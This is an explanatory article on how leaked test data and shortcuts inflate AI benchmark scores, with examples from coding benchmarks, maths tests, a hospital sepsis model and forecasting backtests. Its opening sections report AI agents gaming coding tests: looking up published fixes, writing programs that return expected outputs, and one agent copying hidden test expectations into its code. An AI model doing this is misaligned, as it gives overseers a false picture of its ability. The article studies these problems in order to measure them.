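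Jain also had an AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts. The auditor judged that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes. Those successes account for about 55 points of its original score of 87.1, but the score fell by only 14 points when Opus could no longer look anything up. Opus could apparently have worked out about three quarters of those fixes itself.

Looking up an existing fix is sensible in ordinary work, but it inflates the score because most bugs people bring to a model have no published fix.

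Leaked solutions can also exaggerate progress between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 scored 14.8 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness, with both at their highest effort setting. With the restrictions, the lead was 6.0 points. Opus 4.6's score barely fell because it seldom looked for the answers, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from Opus 4.8 looking them up.

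Testers have begun to prevent this kind of copying. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that its test environment has no network access and no project history from after the original issue. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied fixes from the project history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

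### Programs that return the expected output

A model can also pass without fixing the problem, by writing a program that returns the outputs the tests expect instead of computing them. This program is a small version of Block's stored-table machine, and it is easy to build because the tests try only a few inputs.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) searched for tasks that accept such programs. It sampled 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-bench Pro and found that 23 would pass a wrong program. One of these programs was a table with 16 entries, one for each query in the tests. The search deliberately targeted gaps, so the 23% measures how many tasks can be passed this way, not how often models do it. Jain mentions one real case, in which an agent had obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

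Other benchmarks are harder to fool. The same auditors found only 2 such tasks among 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, another test of work at a computer, and only an attacker that had read the grading code fooled them.

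## Experiments on how much leaked questions raise a score

Researchers would ideally measure how many points a leak adds by comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on the test questions and one not. Companies don't release such pairs, which is why the estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose solutions had leaked, are so rough. Researchers can get around this by writing new questions that closely match the old ones and checking whether a model does worse on them, or by training both copies themselves.

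In models of ordinary size, the gains from training on leaked questions range from nothing measurable to about 20 points. The experiments also show that training on some of a test's questions can raise a model's score on the others, so removing the leaked questions from the test does not always remove the gain.

### How a leak adds to a score

Suppose a model saw a share c of a test's items in training. It gets a fraction m of those items right, and a fraction p of the items it did not see. Its score is then:

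*score = c × m + (1 − c) × p*

If the model saw 30% of the items, gets 95% of those right and gets 50% of the others right, it scores 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.635, or 63.5%. Without the leak it would have scored 50%, so the leak added 13.5 points.

The added part is c × (m − p), so the same leak raises a better model's score by less. A model that could already solve 90% of the items would gain only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

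This simple model assumes that the seen items are no easier than the rest, and that training on them doesn't change the AI system's performance on the rest. The second assumption is false in some of the experiments below.

### GSM1k, a fresh copy of a school mathematics test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. OpenAI published it in 2021, so later models could easily have trained on its test questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from any language model. A model's score on GSM1k estimates p, its accuracy on problems it has not seen.

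This comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team at Scale AI matched them carefully. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took the same number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any problem on which the two disagreed, which left 1,419 of the first 2,108. The team later dropped some more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because language models do worse with large numbers.

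People could hardly tell the two sets apart. When they saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, and guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.

Some models still scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. (The summary by Zhang and colleagues on Scale AI's website still gives the figure from an earlier version of the paper, 13.) Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time lost little or nothing.

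The difference may exist because the companies behind the leading models filtered their training data more carefully, or because those models were so good at arithmetic that a leak could not help them much. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral probably had little reason to keep the test away from its largest model alone. The formula predicts the same pattern, since the gap disappears as p approaches m.

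A model with a gap could still do the problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new set but solved more than half of it, about as many problems as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Under the formula, a 6-point gap at that level means at least 12% of the test was in Phi-2's training data, even if the model had memorized every leaked item perfectly.

However, some of the gap may have come from something other than leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to text they have trained on. This probability had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the size of the gap. Math-Shepherd, which had one of the largest gaps, assigned the text a rather low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their makers had found a few GSM8K problems in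 the training data.

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions. They may collect training data that resembles the test, or train several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Either method would make the model score lower on fresh questions than on the test, and a search of the training data for test questions would find nothing.

### Models trained on a known number of copies

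Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) controlled the leak directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. (This is a different Schaeffer from the one who wrote about Deep Blue.) They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million adjustable numbers, from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems.

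Models trained on up to about ten copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. Scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, even for models that had been trained on the original test 316 times. These models had learned to reproduce solutions, but no mathematics that helped with a slightly different problem. In the formula, m was close to 1 for exact copies and p was close to 0.

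The recitation was also easily disrupted. A language model normally chooses each token with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The drop was largest for long solutions, because a single wrong token can stop the model from reproducing the rest of the memorised text. Training for longer on fresh text also weakened the effect of the leak.

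A single copy left a trace even though it did not raise the score. The researchers measured how improbable the official solutions were under each model, and used the clean models to estimate the lowest value that any amount of clean training could reach. Almost every model trained on even one copy fell below that limit. A test for such traces can therefore correctly detect a leak that added no points.

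These experiments differ greatly from commercial training. The test is about 1.4 million tokens long, and each model trained on 20 tokens per adjustable number, so a hundred copies of the test would make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, of which a hundred copies would be a tiny fraction, although their models are also thousands of times larger and memorise more easily. The small models could not solve competition problems at all, so the experiments can't show how a leak affects a model that can solve half of them without one.

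*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used larger models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and questions that could not have leaked beforehand. A task might be to write a short Python program that keeps the records above a threshold, with four thresholds to choose from. A private list determines which threshold is correct, so nobody could work it out from the task.

For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra numbers that modify a model's behaviour. He trained one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. He could then compare performance on the same task with and without the leak, so any difference could not be due to the leaked tasks being easier.

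Without the leak, the models got about 25% right, as expected from guessing among four options. With it, their scores rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The experiment covered 2,048 tasks, and the gain was clearly above zero for both models and both programming languages.

Singh repeated each training record 32 times, yet the best result with the leak was only 35.7%. A model that has seen an answer many times may therefore get it right much less often than the 95% in the worked example. Singh ran the adapters at less than half their full scale, which probably reduced the effect, so a different setting could have given a different number of points.

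The gains persisted after rewording, unlike those of Schaeffer's small models. They were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 when he changed the structure of the data or the names of the commands. But his models only had to recall which of four values went with a label, whereas Schaeffer's had to write a whole solution. Short facts seem easier to recall in a new setting than long texts.

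LeakScale gives good evidence that leaked answers cause higher scores, but it can't be used to estimate how many points a leak adds on an ordinary test. Its tasks have no legitimate solution, so models could raise their scores only through memory. On an ordinary test, a model would solve some of the leaked items even without the leak.

### Training examples that pose the same problem in other words

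Leaked questions are often worded differently from the test questions. For example, one problem in MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, or turns a list of lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does the same thing with different code. A training example like this, which has the same problem as a test item but in different words, is called a semantic duplicate.

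Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, whose makers publish it. The search worked like this:

1. They took a 1% random sample of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.
2. A program turned each piece of text, and each test item, into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
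3. For each test item, they picked 100 candidates from the closest 0.1% of each of five sets of training data.
4. A language model judged whether each candidate was a duplicate. It had to pose the same task, pose a more general one, or supply the idea needed to solve the test item.
5. A stronger model checked the candidates that the first had accepted.

Every MBPP item and 75.9% of CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate. CodeForces is a set of much harder problems from programming competitions, and its easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

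Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. In a check against 190 pairs labelled by people, it missed 30% of one kind of duplicate in CodeForces. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. At a 5.5% error rate, comparing an item with 100 candidates would almost always produce at least one false duplicate.

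The second check should have caught many of these mistakes, and those mistakes can't explain the MBPP result, where about 40% of the close matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less secure. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces problems whose closest match was a duplicate, because the judge had only one chance to be wrong on each problem.

Developers do filter test questions out of their training data, but their filters mostly look for shared strings of words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the duplicates they had found:

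| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (any shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (any shared run of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the filters they tried, together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Olmo 3's training data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this. Despite these copies, Olmo 3 solved only 36.9% of the ZebraLogic questions in the researchers' test. If it had solved 95% of the copied questions, it would have scored at least 47%, so here too, having a question in the training data was far from a guarantee of a correct answer.

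Some of the semantic duplicates are arguably not leaks. Any large collection of Python code will contain functions that flatten lists, and people who use a coding model ask for them too. So MBPP can be a fair test of whether a model can write common functions, but it is poor evidence of whether the model can solve problems with no counterpart in its training data. CodeForces duplicates are more misleading, because people take a high score on competition problems as a sign that the model can find new solutions.

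### Why gains on unseen questions break the formula

Spiesberger and colleagues next measured how duplicates affect scores. They randomly split each of three tests in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of only one half. Some were exact copies and others were new versions produced by a program. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. One of the tests, MuSR, asks for reasoning about long stories such as murder mysteries.

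| Test | Before training | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

(The MuSR and ZebraLogic rows each show one of several kinds of semantic duplicate.)

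On MuSR, the model improved by about 21 points on stories it had never seen, as much as on those it had seen. According to the formula, the unseen half should have stayed at 66.0% after training on exact copies. That would have put the whole test at about 77%, but the actual score was 87.6%.

Estimating a leak by removing the suspect items, as Wu and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified, can greatly underestimate its effect. On MuSR, the score without the half of the questions the model had seen is 87.3%, so an examiner would conclude that the leak had added 0.3 points when it had added more than 20.

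We can repair the formula by adding a term g for the gain on unseen items:

*score = c × m + (1 − c) × (p + g)*

In the earlier example, a gain of 10 points on unseen items would raise the overall score from 63.5% to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%. The leak would then have added 20.5 points instead of 13.5.

A fresh copy of the test does not reveal g either. GSM1k was designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, so a model that had learned the peculiarities of GSM8K problems would do well on both. The small gaps between the leading models' scores on the two tests are good evidence that the models did not depend on memorised answers, but much weaker evidence that they would do equally well on arithmetic in another form.

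Whether g counts as inflation depends on how far the gain extends. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for a gain that extends to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. Their control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of detective stories, where Olmo 3's score stayed at about 28%. But guessing gives about 24% there, so the stories may have been too hard for the model to improve on. Their control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions (unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles) that has little to do with logic puzzles.

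The best control for MBPP was HumanEval, a second programming test. Olmo 3 could already solve a good part of it, so its score could either rise or fall. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like ordinary learning than shallow generalization. Training on exact copies did not raise the score and may have lowered it slightly.

The claim that the gains are shallow is therefore less certain than the claim that they exist. On MuSR, some of the improvement may have come from Claude's worked solutions teaching Olmo 3 a better way to work through a detective story, and a better teacher model did produce larger gains. But training on the most similar non-duplicate texts hardly helped on MuSR or MBPP, so similar subject matter was not enough to produce the gains.

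### Gains at a realistic rate of duplication

In the experiments above, the models trained only on duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a mix closer to real training. From their MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then trained each of three models twice, once on 10,000 ordinary examples and once with 500 of those replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. Each run went through its examples ten times.

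| Model | Gain on seen items | Gain on unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

These gains are relative to the same model after clean training. The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. Halfway through training, the two Olmo versions did equally well on unseen items, and part of the later difference came from the clean version's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. Compared with the clean version's halfway score, the gain would be only about 5 points. The two Qwen models are stronger evidence because they had clear gains by the halfway point.

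The rate may also be unrealistic. It comes from MBPP, whose simple functions are common on the web, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. All 125 items also had duplicates at once, so one training example in 20 was a MuSR story. A developer who deliberately made practice material for a test could easily reach that share, but ordinary web text would probably not contain so much of one kind of puzzle.

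The gain could be bigger or smaller for larger models. Commercial developers train on far more text than the Olmo team, including a lot of artificial text that they produce by rewording existing material, so their training data probably contains more semantic duplicates. But their models also start from a higher p, so a leak can add less.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider the objection to their work that developers may not need their models to generalize far. A model trained on nearly every common task will be useful even if it performs badly on anything new. They accept this, but reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer keep training and testing apart. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models, because a score can be partly shallow and still reflect some real ability.

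### Soofi S and the rephrased GPQA questions

In July 2026, the release of Soofi S showed how rewording can put test questions into training data. Soofi S is an open model from a German consortium and has about 32 billion adjustable numbers. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* reports that it beat other fully open models, including the larger version of Olmo 3, on tests in German, English and programming.

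The consortium had also published its training data, and outsiders who examined it found that reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had leaked into it. One dataset, QA-base, was supposed to contain only reworded questions from the training parts of 25 standard benchmarks, which developers may use for practice. In response, the consortium documented the incident in version 3.0 of its technical report, and The Decoder added a statement on the allegation of overtraining to its article.

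Filters that look for shared strings of words would probably have missed these questions, as they missed most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data. The questions' effect on the score is harder to estimate. Schaeffer's models gained nothing on reworded problems, but Soofi S is nearly a hundred times the size of the largest of them. The models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that trained on reworded MuSR stories are a closer comparison, and they did gain.

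Even without the mistake, QA-base would have given Soofi S practice with questions in the style of 25 tests. The rules allow this, but this kind of training could raise g, the gain on unseen questions. A rival model without such practice might score lower on those tests but work just as well in real use.

Outsiders could find the problems with Soofi S and Olmo 3 only because the developers of both had published their data. They can't run the same check on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that concluding Olmo has an unusual amount of contamination would be unfair and would give developers a reason to keep their data secret.

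### Whether private tests last longer

Keeping questions secret to prevent leaks may do less than people expect to preserve a test's usefulness. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the best models score so close together near the top that the test no longer separates them. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60, and no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests.

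The sample contained 56 public tests and only four private ones. If private tests became saturated half as often as public ones, we would expect one saturated private test instead of two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes no difference.

This evidence also concerns saturation rather than inflation. A test can become saturated because its answers leaked or because the best models have learned to do the tasks in it. If five models solve 95% of a secret test without having seen the questions, the test is saturated but the scores are accurate. Keeping a test private can therefore keep its scores meaningful without delaying saturation.

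Akhtar and colleagues found that the size and age of a test predicted saturation better than secrecy did. Their finding about size partly follows from how they measure saturation. They divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by an estimate of chance variation, which is smaller for larger tests. The saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the result of that division, and an index of 1 means that the two scores are identical.

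For example, suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. On a test with 400 items, the index is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation. On a test with 10,000 items, the same scores give an index of about 0.47, which counts as moderate. The larger test separates models better, but its lower index does not show that it is harder to leak or to practise for.

A test's age had a modest effect. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually fit their models to any fixed test, even if no question leaks. They recommend replacing questions regularly, which limits both this fitting and memorisation. Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age. One of their examples was ARC,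 a puzzle test designed to resist built-in answers and practice, but the best models have since scored above 95%.

### What an inflated score can still tell

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but researchers can fix them. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He has also studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. In 2012, for instance, a neural network's clear win on the image test ImageNet started the boom in deep learning.

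The simple formula suggests one reason why a flawed test can still guide research. Suppose two models can solve 50% and 70% of new questions, and both have seen 30% of the test and get 95% of that part right. They score 63.5% and 77.5%. Both scores are too high, and the lead has shrunk from 20 points to 14. But the better model is still ahead, so a researcher who only wants to know which method works better would choose correctly.

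The ranking of two models becomes unreliable when one has seen much more of the test than the other. A model that can solve 60% of new questions and has seen none of the test scores 60%, which is below the weaker model's 63.5%. Even without leaked questions, the ranking can become unreliable if one developer trains heavily on the style of a test and another does not. Hardt and two co-authors call this "training on the test task", and Spiesberger and colleagues regard it as closely related to their own results. They recommend that developers report, beside each benchmark, a second test from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If only the benchmark score rises, the developer has probably trained for the benchmark.

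## Sepsis alerts and forecasting tests that used information from later

Leakage can also happen without copied questions, when a test includes information from after the moment by which a system has to make its prediction. This makes the test too easy. For example, a sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals scored well on past records, but when researchers counted only its predictions from before treatment began, it did no better than chance. Forecasting tests have the same weakness when they ask language models about events that have already happened. AI forecasters have since also done very well on questions whose answers nobody knew yet.

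### How an antibiotic order gives away the diagnosis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs can fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 to warn staff early. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 20 minutes from the patient's record. One of its inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics.

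Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:20 the model receives the orders as input and its risk score rises. At 13:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the criteria will conclude that the model predicted sepsis nearly three hours early, even though the score rose 20 minutes after the doctor placed the orders.

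The model would also have access to the order in ordinary use. But hospitals most need the alert for patients whose doctors have not noticed anything, and those patients have no such order.

Doctors' suspicions also affected what the model learned to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, explains that Epic defined the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when.

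### The Michigan studies and Epic's replies

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021) at the University of Michigan. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

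Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is roughly one in 14 of the study's 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis.

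Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. He said the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

Even 0.63 gave the model credit for some cases that doctors had already spotted. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers scored the model on three sets of predictions:

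| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes predictions about patients who already had sepsis. In the last row, 5% of alerts were correct, but 4.9% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, so staff could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

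Leakage does not explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions are harder and the record contains less to base them on. The researchers also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories, but no orders. It fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the Epic model's drop may have come from the harder task. The Epic model still could not pick out sepsis patients at this hospital before their doctors acted.

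This time Epic replied that the model had helped patients elsewhere. A spokesperson told Becker's (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had linked it to 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and to antibiotics arriving about 40 minutes sooner. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose care teams could see the alert got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care.

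These results are compatible with the Michigan ones. An alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still prompt the rest of the staff to act. The model may also work better in some hospitals than in others.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before Wong's study came out, and released it in August 2022. Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of the illness. Epic also began to recommend that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

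The new version is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that were using the new version. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across these systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. For predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. This small drop suggests that it depends little on doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

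However, the definition of a case depends partly on doctors' decisions. Under the version of Sepsis-3 in this study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would not appear as a case, so the study can't show whether the model would have caught it. The alerts were also live, so an alert may have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals switched models, which makes this less of a worry.

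The Sepsis-3 criteria may also set the deadline too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition. A model can therefore raise an alert several hours before the official time and still be too late to help. The new version also raises many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of its alerts to catch one case that begins within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

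Leakage of this and other kinds is common in research that uses machine learning. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), found that it affected 294 papers in 17 fields. When they corrected the errors in studies that claimed to predict civil wars, the complex models did no better than much older statistical methods.

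### How the outcome gets into a forecasting test

The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but that can take months or years, so researchers often use backtesting instead. They choose a past date, try to limit the model to information from before it, and ask about something that has happened since. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information about the outcome can leak into such a test in several ways.

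The 2024 Nobel Peace Prize is a good example. In October of that year it went to Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors. Suppose that in late 2025 a researcher backtests a new model as of 30 September 2024 and asks whether Nihon Hidankyo will win. There are three ways for the answer to get in:

1. The model trained on text from 2025, so it has probably read that Nihon Hidankyo won.
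2. The model may find the result through a search engine, even if the researcher limits the search to earlier pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the organisation and allowed only pages from January to September 2024, one result bore the date 14 January but highlighted the prize. Site owners often update a page without changing its date.
3. The researcher probably thought of this question because Nihon Hidankyo won. In September 2024 people could have asked about many other candidates, nearly all of whom lost. A model that knows someone wrote the question afterwards has a reason to answer yes.

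Choosing a model whose training ended before the event helps with the first problem, but developers' stated cutoff dates are not exact. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They admit this could have been a lucky guess, because by October the press was already discussing a visit. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

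Search engines can also reveal later information through how they rank old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Sometimes the date of a test reveals the answer. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. But if a 2025 test includes this as a settled question, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

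Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for reasons like these. This may raise scores only slightly. A model that would otherwise get half of that 3.8% right would gain only about 2 percentage points in accuracy by getting them all right. The problem is worse with questions that researchers write from old news reports. In one such dataset, even weak programs got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts in the questions.

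### How much a partial leak is worth

A model does not need to remember the outcome clearly to benefit from a leak. Researchers usually mark forecasts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it did not. Lower is better. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The error then shrinks to 1 − w of its former size, and squaring gives:

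*score with the leak = (1 − w)² × honest score*

Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given Nihon Hidankyo a 4% chance of winning the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, which it won. The model's Brier score would be (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, where 0 is perfect. If a vague memory of the result moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 52%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.23.

A leak helps much less when the outcome was no surprise. If the model would have given the winner a 90% chance without the leak, its score would have been 0.01, and knowing the result could lower that by at most 0.01. Two backtests with the same number of leaked outcomes can therefore be inflated by very different amounts.

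The usual check for leakage is to see whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can give a false alarm. They tested five leading models on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None of the models should have seen the outcomes, but four of the five still did clearly better on the earlier questions. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without some outside reference, no number of backtest scores is enough to tell this effect from leakage.

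One such reference is an older model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the new model's average Brier score is 0.15 for events before its cutoff and 0.21 for later ones, while the older model's goes from 0.20 to 0.23 on the same questions. The older model had no leaked answers, so its rise of 0.03 must have another cause. Subtracting that from the new model's rise of 0.06 leaves 0.03 as the estimated effect of the leak. This works only if time affects both models equally, and a control that is too weak will make the leak look bigger than it is.

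Zhang and Stadie used methods like this on leading models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, though their methods could have missed a small effect. A backtest can therefore be sound even when its scores look suspicious under the usual check.

Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not work well. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More (2026)* attributes this to the fact that models cannot reliably judge when they could have known something. It proposes splitting the model's stated reasons into separate claims and checking the date of each one. This can catch a forecast that openly relies on later news, but a model may also be influenced by information it does not mention.

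### Tournaments on events that have not happened yet

In a live forecasting tournament, the answers cannot leak because they do not exist yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such tournaments for AI systems in a series called FutureEval, which it describes as resistant to contamination for this reason (Metaculus, 2026). In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions about events between January and May.

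For some time, live results were much less impressive than backtests. According to *AI forecasting in 2026 (2026)*, a review of 11 analyses, professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments and were still ahead in May. Most claims that bots had matched the best humans came from backtests, and nobody had reliably reproduced those results on a large set of live questions. This is a good reason to distrust the claims, but we can't tell from it how much leakage raised the backtest scores, because the systems and questions were different. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same system on equally hard backtest and live questions.

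The live results then improved quickly. In July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The sceptics had been right that the backtests were poor evidence, but AI systems were soon forecasting well in live tests.

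One tournament is limited evidence. A forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI company that competes, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that results like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Luck also matters. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can assume one outcome of a big election and base all its other forecasts on it. This often fails badly, but it gives a better chance of first place than honest uncertainty does. Luck is a less likely explanation for three of the top five places, unless most entrants were AI systems.

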